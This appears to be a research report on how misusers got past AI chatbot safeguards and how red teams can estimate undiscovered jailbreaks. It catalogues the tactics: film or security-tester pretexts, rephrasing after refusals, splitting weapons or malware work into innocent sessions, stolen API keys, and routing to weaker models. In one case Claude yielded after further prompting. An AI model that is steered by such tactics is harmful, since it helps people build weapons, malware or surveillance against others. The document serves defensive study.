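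None of this shows whether the 832 users relied on public jailbreaks. ATT&CK describes what an attacker does to a victim, not how the attacker gets an AI model to help. Its "defense evasion" category covers 84% of the accounts, but the term means hiding from the victim's security software, not getting past Claude's safeguards. The individual cases are better evidence of how users got past those safeguards.

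### Pretexts and persistence

Some offenders use tricks that are well known on jailbreak forums. Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, including some from a faction aligned with Islamic State, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. They told her that foreign operatives had run in-person AI training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session, and that trainers showed commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots.

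According to Chow (2026) in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, the trainers brought laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. ASIS International adds that the trainers supplied paid subscriptions and that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people to answer questions from the field.

They seem to have taught simple methods. Former insurgents said they often got past restrictions by disguising their requests as legitimate projects, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026). Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?* gives the example of claiming to need the information for a film. The fighters also questioned several chatbots and compared the answers.

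A fictional pretext is among the most familiar public jailbreaks, and role-playing scenarios make up much of the collection that Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023. So a very secretive organisation can still use ordinary methods. A red team could have tested for what the trainers taught without knowing about the training sessions. It might still have missed how the group worked, since one tester spending an afternoon with one chatbot is not much like a team of 20 people sharing methods across several chatbots.

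This evidence comes from former fighters' memories, and no chat logs confirm it. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes one fighter's claim that there was "nothing we haven't received an answer on", but that claim sounds exaggerated. Some of the help may have needed no jailbreak. After trenches stopped an assault on a military base, commanders asked how to modify their motorcycles to jump over them, a question that could also have a harmless purpose. But other fighters described getting advice on explosives, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

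The espionage group with the score of 100 also used a pretext. Anthropic reported that the group's operators had posed as employees of legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. This cover story is harder to reject than a film project, because real security testers ask for many of the same things as intruders. Google reported in November 2025 that a group linked to China had similarly told Gemini, Google's model, that its members were taking part in a hacking competition.

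Other offenders kept asking after Claude refused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user linked to a Chinese police academy. The user asked Claude for a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

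Claude also refused parts of the work on a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and identified one document as political defamation. The platform's operators, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, settled on milder wording and continued to build it.

Most people who have used a chatbot would think to reword a refused request. But this takes several messages, and the large public collections leave out multi-turn conversations. A red team that replayed single prompts would therefore test rewording only if someone on the team also kept trying after the model refused.

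### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

People who hold the system-level position expect attackers to split harmful projects into innocent-looking requests, and several offenders did. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human engineers to write guidance software for weapons. Its projects included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

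Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions, so no single session revealed the purpose. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Banning the accounts stopped further use of Claude, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

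An Iranian malware developer did much the same with free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the project into ordinary web-development tasks over later, smaller sessions. The campaign produced fake login pages and spyware that recorded keystrokes.

A red team that tested only the direct requests would have accurately recorded a 90% refusal rate but learned little about what the developer could build from the pieces. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in October 2025. Its models had refused direct requests for malware from Russian-speaking users, who then asked for separate pieces of code that they could assemble themselves.

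In other cases, the harm happened entirely outside the conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-playing companion app, and no individual exchange showed that users were paying to talk to what they thought were humans. As part of a scheme to get around European trade controls, a Russian procurement manager asked Claude to draft requests for quotes and look up suppliers, and each of these tasks looked routine.

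The idea of dividing up a project is publicly known, but the wording of the requests depends on the project, so nobody can copy it from a forum and reuse it for another. To test for this tactic, a red team would have to choose a harmful goal, plan the pieces and see whether monitoring connected them.

### Stolen keys

Several of the criminals used Claude at someone else's expense. Programs connect to AI models with an API key, a code that identifies which customer's account to charge. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software packages for keys that their owners had exposed by mistake. The hacktivist then used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

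The hacktivist switched between stolen keys, which mixed their requests with those of the legitimate owners and helped hide the activity, as well as providing free computing. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid, took AI keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In early 2025, Microsoft accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI services and reselling the access.

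One Russian-speaking criminal cared more about getting a better model than about getting one for free. After stealing keys from an AI vendor, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success. A bounty programme for prompts would not have revealed this plan, because it depended on breaking into Anthropic's business partners.

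Anthropic does not explain how the hacktivist or the ShinyHunters affiliates got Claude to help with break-ins once they had access. Nor does it explain this for its longest case, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. These attackers may also have used jailbreaks, or their requests may have looked enough like ordinary security work to get past the safeguards.

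### Scientists who went around the classifiers

The same publication includes five biology cases, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists involved intended harm. Their research was dual-use, meaning it could help develop either medicines or weapons. The cases matter to a red team because they show how determined experts respond when safeguards obstruct their work.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

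Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then added a software test to the platform that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. The operator had stopped trying to get the best-defended model to answer, as someone looking for a jailbreak would, and wanted to keep sensitive requests away from it.

The classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked the kind of bird flu work that one researcher was doing, so the researcher instead spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they probably reduced what the researcher got from Claude.

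Both cases fit the work-averse model, and neither involved a clever prompt. A developer that judged its safeguards only by how many jailbreaks they stopped would not learn where the blocked users went.

The other three users met little resistance. One, a customer of a reseller, used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed the request because the research was dual-use and aimed to weaken the virus. The other two worked on venoms and toxins, and the classifier allowed most of that work too, because Anthropic had designed it to keep known weapons away from novices. Anthropic argues that experts can hide bad intentions behind plausible research, so it can offer such abilities safely only if it checks who the users are.

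### A company that searched for its own jailbreaks

In these records, an AI company came closest to running a private jailbreak laboratory. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission, a practice called distillation. One of them, which Anthropic does not name at this point, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign.

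The case for hypothesised attacks implies that a well-funded group would search systematically, as this company did. But the company used what it found almost at once, although the argument about withholding suggests it would wait. Perhaps it had little to gain from waiting, since it wanted training data for its next model and could use many answers before Anthropic reacted.

Zhipu, which operates outside China as Z.ai, first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up after finding that the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

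Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that in the same week, three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic illicit distillation. The agencies' accusation supports the general claim, but not the details of the 12,000 tests.

### Twelve cases compared

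The next table compares these methods with the public jailbreak collections. Anthropic is the source for every case except the Boko Haram one, but it did not supply the answers in the last two columns. Those answers depend on how the collections treat each kind of method, and the opposite answer would also be reasonable for some.

| Actor | How the actor got help | Does this class of method circulate publicly? | Would testing led by public jailbreaks have covered it? |
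|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram factions | Disguised dangerous requests as harmless projects | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage group disclosed in November 2025 | Posed as security testers and had Claude run the attack | The pretext does | Partly |
| User linked to a Chinese police academy | Repeated a refused request in other words | Yes | Partly |
| Operators of the Malaysian election platform | Agreed milder wording after refusals | Yes | Partly |
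| Weapons group in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | As an idea, not as a prompt | No |
| Iranian malware developer | Divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks | As an idea, not as a prompt | No |
| Dating-app studio | Used a normal role-playing set-up for a fraud | Role-play does, but the model had nothing to refuse | No |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Used stolen API keys | Among hackers, not in jailbreak collections | No |
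| ShinyHunters affiliates | Used API keys stolen from victims | Among hackers, not in jailbreak collections | No |
| Platform for life scientists | Disguised its location and sent refused requests to another company's model | Not in jailbreak collections | No |
| Bird flu researcher | Disguised location and used weaker models | Not in jailbreak collections | No |
| AI company collecting Claude's reasoning | Tested 12,000 techniques in private | Unknown | Unclear |

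Testing led by public jailbreaks would have fully covered one of the twelve cases, partly covered three and missed seven. The remaining case is unclear. Without the two biology cases, whose actors may have meant no harm, such testing would have missed five of ten.

The seven missed cases support the system-level position more than the argument for hidden techniques. Three of the actors hid the harm by dividing the work or using innocent instructions. Two stole access, and two went to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic does not credit any of them with a brilliant new prompt. It also observes that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique for attacking victims. The intruders used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment.

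Anthropic found that at least two groups also used free, public toolkits that direct AI agents through a break-in. This fits the idea that attackers use ready-made tools, but a collection of jailbreak prompts would not include these toolkits. A red team that wants to learn from public material should collect them too.

The low score for public jailbreaks may partly reflect the success of defences against them. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, Google's threat analysts described offenders who pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini with small changes and asked for malware, which Gemini refused to provide. People who fail this way rarely become case studies, so a list of successful offenders leaves out most of the people the first position is about. If developers stopped testing public jailbreaks because few offenders on the list used them, the prompts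 might start to work again and offenders would return to them.

### The records are a second streetlight

Case studies of misuse also cover only visible attacks, so they share some of the defects of the jailbreak collections. A malicious user appears in them only if the developer notices the misuse, learns enough to describe it and decides to publish.

Many of the malicious users Anthropic noticed had been careless. Three Iranian propaganda units used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in the conversation. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts but named the program that ran them "fake_news_3.py". Two other investigations began with outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that tracks Russian influence in Africa. An offender who used neutral language and attracted no outside attention would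 have been much harder to find.

The platform for life scientists sent part of its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which does not store the content of conversations. Its users continued to reach Claude this way even after Anthropic had banned the accounts it could find.

Choosing which cases to publish adds a different bias. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Suppose a developer catches 1,000 offenders, of whom 900 copied public jailbreaks and 100 used unusual methods. If it publishes three of the 900, because they are much alike, and nine of the 100, then unusual methods make up three-quarters of its published cases but were used by only a tenth of the offenders it caught.

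The table may show signs of this. The Boko Haram case is the only one that did not come from an AI company, and the only one that testing with public jailbreaks would clearly have covered. Juelich found it by talking to offenders, so a company's preference for novel cases could not have influenced its selection. One case proves little, but a few more such studies could show whether the companies' records overrepresent unusual methods.

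Research on ordinary cybersecurity has found that commercial interests affect what companies report. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) compared public reports from security firms with those from independent research centres. The firms concentrated on sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which usually cannot afford their services. The researchers concluded that the firms' reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence, and that scholars who rely on them get a distorted picture of cyber conflict.

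An AI company has somewhat different incentives. Anthropic does not need victims to become its customers, and its cases include many attacks on dissidents, journalists and religious minorities. But it sells access to Claude and has views on how governments should treat its competitors. It benefits from stories about catching dangerous people and has less reason to describe failures that outsiders don't know about. Still, in the Chinese police cases, it admits that one user overcame a refusal and that Claude helped another across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

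The records also contain little evidence about the most capable models. The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one case, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Stronger safeguards may push offenders towards weaker models, as they did with Zhipu and the bird flu researcher. Anthropic may also not have noticed the misuse yet, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and the records end in August. The records therefore cannot show what attackers do when only the most capable model will serve their purpose.

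Developers could remove some of these biases with little extra work. Guru and colleagues already had a written summary of what each of the 832 users did. If Anthropic also recorded how each user tried to get past the safeguards, and included those who tried a public jailbreak and failed, it could publish the totals without revealing any method. Readers could then see how common each route is among all the offenders Anthropic catches, though the totals would still leave out anyone it never noticed.

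## What expert testers find and how much stays undiscovered

Authorised testers can fill some of the gaps in companies' misuse records, because they search for weaknesses deliberately and report what they find. If they mostly find more effective versions of public jailbreaks, the developer's folder is a fair guide to what skilled people can do. It is a much poorer guide if they find other kinds of jailbreak, or keep finding new ones for as long as they look.

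### How long experts need

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but finding one is taking longer. For biological misuse, the later of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak as the earlier one. That matches the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies reported.

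The improvement is uneven. Davies put the figure at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explains about a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. He credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. A red team that hears "seven hours" should ask which kind of harm the figure covers, since a jailbreak for fraud may still take minutes.

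### What experts send in

Bounty results are harder to summarise. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early test of classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks, records 113 jailbreak reports submitted through HackerOne. To estimate how long participants had worked, the researchers divided each person's activity into blocks of time, chose the block length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, and multiplied the number of blocks by that length. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, so the figure of "thousands of hours of red teaming" may be too high.

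*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, the British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers attacking real safeguards. Nineteen disguise the request and the answer with a cipher, and the other nine use role-play and similar devices. Some use one technique, and others combine several.

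All of these classes also circulate in public. Judging by this collection, experts stand out more for combining and adapting familiar ideas than for inventing new ones. But every jailbreak in it uses a fixed template, so it can't show how often experts succeed by adjusting to a model's replies over a long conversation.

### Two models under heavy testing

Testing of Claude Fable 5 before its launch found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks someone will likely find one eventually, and aims to make producing one very expensive.

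A search that finds no universal jailbreaks still limits how common they can be. If they turn up at random, at a steady average of one per 333 hours of work, a team has a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. So 1,000 hours without a find make a higher rate unlikely. This is reassuring about lone attackers, but ten people working full time put in 400 hours a week, and at one find per 333 hours they would expect to succeed within days.

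OpenAI's models fared worse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the most intensive safeguard testing the company had done. Four private firms looked for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, and OpenAI ran automated searches that used over 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip.

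The company tested the best jailbreak it had found automatically on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps each. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

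AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, including some that kept working through long tasks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it was told about before launch, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. A score of 0% against one known attack evidently didn't rule out similar attacks.

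AISI also took part in testing Fable 5, but the difference between the two models' results may partly reflect the test conditions. OpenAI gave AISI unusual inside information, including the exact wording of its policies and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Anthropic's statement does not describe its testers' access.

### How far public techniques go

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured what someone could achieve with little more than public ideas. They work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. They wrote software to combine 67 simple techniques, mostly from papers, code collections and online communities. Its rules allowed more than 100 million combinations, from which they drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques.

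The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round too, on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
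|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

This strongly supports starting from visible jailbreaks for the two weaker models, since an attacker needs no new idea to break those models. But replaying the collected prompts unchanged would not have been enough. Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate online. To benefit from public jailbreaks, a red team has to take them apart and recombine them.

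The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than random ones, but largely against the same models and in the same areas. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five areas, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The researchers conclude that the expert made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. The study's design partly guarantees this result, because the expert could use only the 67 techniques and had to spread the work evenly over 23 core ones. An expert without these limits might have found different weak points.

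Finding no successes in 1,000 random draws suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Out of 100 million combinations, that could still leave nearly 300,000 that work. The automated judge also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people, which makes a count of zero slightly less reliable. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

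GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest comparison between public techniques and expert work. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 tries, whereas AISI had found them in every round. But the two groups did not test under equal conditions, because AISI had inside information and OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported before Timm and colleagues ran their test in July. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at scale, though they consider them particularly effective against the most robust models. Public techniques therefore seem to reveal a lot about poorly defended models and much less about well-defended ones.

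### Testers are not attackers

An authorised tester works under different conditions from a capable malicious actor, and the differences do not all point the same way.

| | Authorised tester | Capable malicious actor |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Paid time and sometimes vast computing power, but usually a deadline | Anything from one person's evenings to a government's budget, with no need to stop at launch |
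| Information | May see how the safeguards judge each attempt | Sees only an answer, a refusal or a block |
| Fear of a ban | None during the test | Any failed attempt may cost an account |
| Domain skill | Knows jailbreaking well, but perhaps not biology or weapons | May know the subject well and have to learn jailbreaking |
| End result | Can report a harmful answer that meets the scoring rules | Needs the whole project to work |

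Testers are more successful than outsiders would be because they have more information and don't get banned. The firms that tested GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Many had tested earlier OpenAI models and brought their methods with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that independent researchers who probe for harmful answers break developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not cover this work.

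Attackers' need for a working result also helps defenders, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that a cyberattacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that jailbreaking each one separately would take a lot of effort. This is why the company worries most about universal jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for an expert who needs help with only one step, since a narrow jailbreak may be enough.

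Testing deadlines favour attackers, who can keep trying after testers stop. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis to plot the chance of having found at least one jailbreak against the number of strategies tried. Two models may have the same success rate after 100 strategies, even though one was usually jailbroken on the third and the other on the ninetieth. An attacker who could try only a few strategies would break only the first model. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, this suggests that trying more strategies would find more jailbreaks.

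Extending the curve beyond the test requires an assumption about how attempts are related. If attempts are independent and succeed 1% of the time on average, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which an attacker keeps trying the same request. Suppose the average is 1% because one request in ten has a 10% chance of success on each try and the other nine have none. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request then has at most about a 10% chance of getting it, however often she tries, while someone who will accept any harmful answer and keeps trying different requests will nearly always get one.

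*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) attempted a bigger extrapolation, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest chance that any of 10,000 to 90,000 later queries would draw out an unwanted answer. Its better method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That is useful for planning, but both sets of queries came from the same generated pool, whereas capable malicious actors would write their own.

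### Estimating the chance that the next find is new

A red team can use its own results to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose it records 60 successful attacks and sorts them by technique. Some techniques appear several times, while 18 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a technique not yet on the list is

number of techniques seen once ÷ total number of finds = 18/60 = 30%.

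We can see why by removing one of the 60 finds at random and treating it as the next one. It will look new only if no other find uses its technique, which is true of 18 of the 60.

Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating testing like an ecologist's search for species, where each distinct behaviour of a program is a species and each test input is a sighting.

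The approach helps even when testers have found nothing serious. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. A red team could apply this by sorting the reactions of a model's safeguards into kinds. If 10,000 attempts produced 20 kinds of reaction that each appeared only once, the next attempt has roughly a 0.2% chance of producing a new kind. A first universal jailbreak would be a new kind of reaction, so the chance that the next attempt finds one should be no higher than that.

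The estimate is rough when there are few finds. *STADS* cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n for n finds, so with 60 finds the typical error could be as large as 13 percentage points. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate as a cautious guide for deciding when to release software, because it overstates the risk on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% when the true risk averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true risk in 47% of the runs, so a developer can't rely on it as a firm ceiling.

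A bigger problem is that the estimate applies only to searches like the ones it was based on. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast a program that generates random inputs with a population of people using the software. The same formula works for both, but the result means something different for each. Likewise, the 30% is the chance that this red team's next find will be new to the team. It doesn't apply to the next find of a chemist with other ideas, unless she searches much as the team does.

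The red team also has to count repeats. A bounty programme that rewards only new jailbreaks discourages duplicate reports, and a database with duplicates removed keeps one entry per technique. Every technique on such a list appears once, so the formula gives 100%. A developer can't apply it to the 113 HackerOne reports, for example, without knowing how many described the same technique.

Even deciding what counts as the same technique takes judgement. If every combination in the FAR.AI experiment were its own kind, every success would be new. If only the 23 core techniques counted, testers would soon have seen them all. Timm and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the cost of a jailbreak, and discounted combinations that shared ingredients. They measured the overlap between two combinations by dividing the number of techniques in both by the number in either, leaving out techniques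 common to all. For k equally promising jailbreaks with the same overlap r between every pair, their formula for the effective number reduces to

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten jailbreaks that overlap by half count as only about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). Grok's 385 successes are therefore weak evidence of 385 separate vulnerabilities.

Researchers have applied these methods to what language models know. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes earlier uses of Good–Turing to estimate facts that a model has memorised but not yet produced, and warns that these estimates have extremely high variance. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) asked a model the same question 15 times and estimated how many more meanings its answers might contain. Methods designed to estimate the total number of kinds gave figures that were too high. A red team with a few dozen successes has a similarly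 small sample.

### Estimating how many remain

Good–Turing estimates the probability that the next jailbreak will use an unseen technique, but the same probability could come from three fairly common unseen techniques or 300 rare ones. Capture–recapture estimates how many there are. Ecologists mark some fish, release them, and check how many in the next catch are marked. Red teams can instead compare two lists of techniques and count how many appear on both.

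Suppose team A finds 20 jailbreaks and team B finds 15, with 5 on both lists. Team B found a quarter of A's jailbreaks (5 of 20). If it found a quarter of all the others too, its 15 are a quarter of the total:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 different jailbreaks (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. This estimate is sensitive to chance, since the total would be 75 if the teams had 4 jailbreaks in common and 50 if they had 6.

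The calculation assumes that finding a jailbreak on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Now suppose both teams began by reading the same public collections and share 12 finds. The estimate falls to

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The teams have found 23 different jailbreaks, so the formula implies that only 2 remain.

But there could still be 60 jailbreaks. Suppose 16 of them resemble public posts and 44 do not. Team A finds 15 of the 16 and 5 of the 44, while team B finds 13 and 2. Even if the teams search independently within each group, they would share about 12 jailbreaks, nearly all from the public group (15 × 13 / 16 is about 12.2). Together they would miss 37. The formula underestimates the total because both teams searched the public group thoroughly but found few of the other jailbreaks.

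Doing the calculation separately for each group would help only a little. In the second group, the teams probably have no finds in common, so the formula would divide by zero. The developer would learn that the number could be large, but not how large.

Real red teams are unlikely to be independent. One professional team in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* had copied its methods from Twitter, and the same firms test OpenAI's models launch after launch. A developer could get a better estimate by hiring one team from another field and keeping it away from public collections. The developer would also have to avoid assigning each team different kinds of attack. That division is efficient, but the teams might then have only one find in common, which would raise the estimate to 300.

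Comparing private finds with public ones would reveal more than comparing two similar teams. In RAND's study of zero-day exploits, outsiders disclosed about 6% of a private stockpile in a typical year. If a specialist team's jailbreaks overlapped that little with a developer's folder, the folder would be a poor sample of what specialists can find.

### When the search adapts

Both estimators assume a fixed set of jailbreaks and the same odds on every draw. Testers break the second assumption as soon as they learn from a success. Suppose the team with 60 finds spends the next day producing 40 variations on a technique it already knows works. It now has 100 finds but still 18 techniques seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate drops from 30% to 18%, even though the team has learned nothing about the unseen techniques.

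The developer breaks the first assumption by fixing what testers report. Each fix removes some jailbreaks and may make others possible. For GPT-5.6, AISI was therefore testing a slightly different system in every round, and pooling the jailbreaks it found as if they came from a single system would give a misleading total. Either estimator would require the developer to leave the safeguards unchanged until the teams had finished, which conflicts with fixing dangerous jailbreaks quickly.

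The 30% figure applies least well to a capable malicious actor because she adapts to the defence. If the developer blocks every technique on the red team's list, she has to try others, so the chance that her next success is new to the developer becomes 100%. How long that success takes depends on how hard the remaining techniques are to find, which neither estimator measures.

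## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak severity scale

In June 2026, one jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and building a defence against the technique it described. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for doing so.

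### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work in the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, after thousands of hours of testing.

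Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June to warn him that people could jailbreak the models. It isn't clear whose idea the tests were. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

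On Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, according to a source familiar with the company. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

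### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the formal reason in a letter on 12 June. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on a power in a 2018 export control law that his department had never used. Some export control experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and nobody exports it.

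Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a fuller account that David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave on X. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

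Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the vulnerabilities Amazon had reported, and the agency replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). Administration officials also claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). These accounts don't describe the tasks that the jailbroken model completed, so the claim is hard to check.

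Another reason for the suspension had little to do with how broad the jailbreak was. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Even a short delay would have been useful for that purpose.

Suspicion about China may also have contributed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. But the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist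 Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

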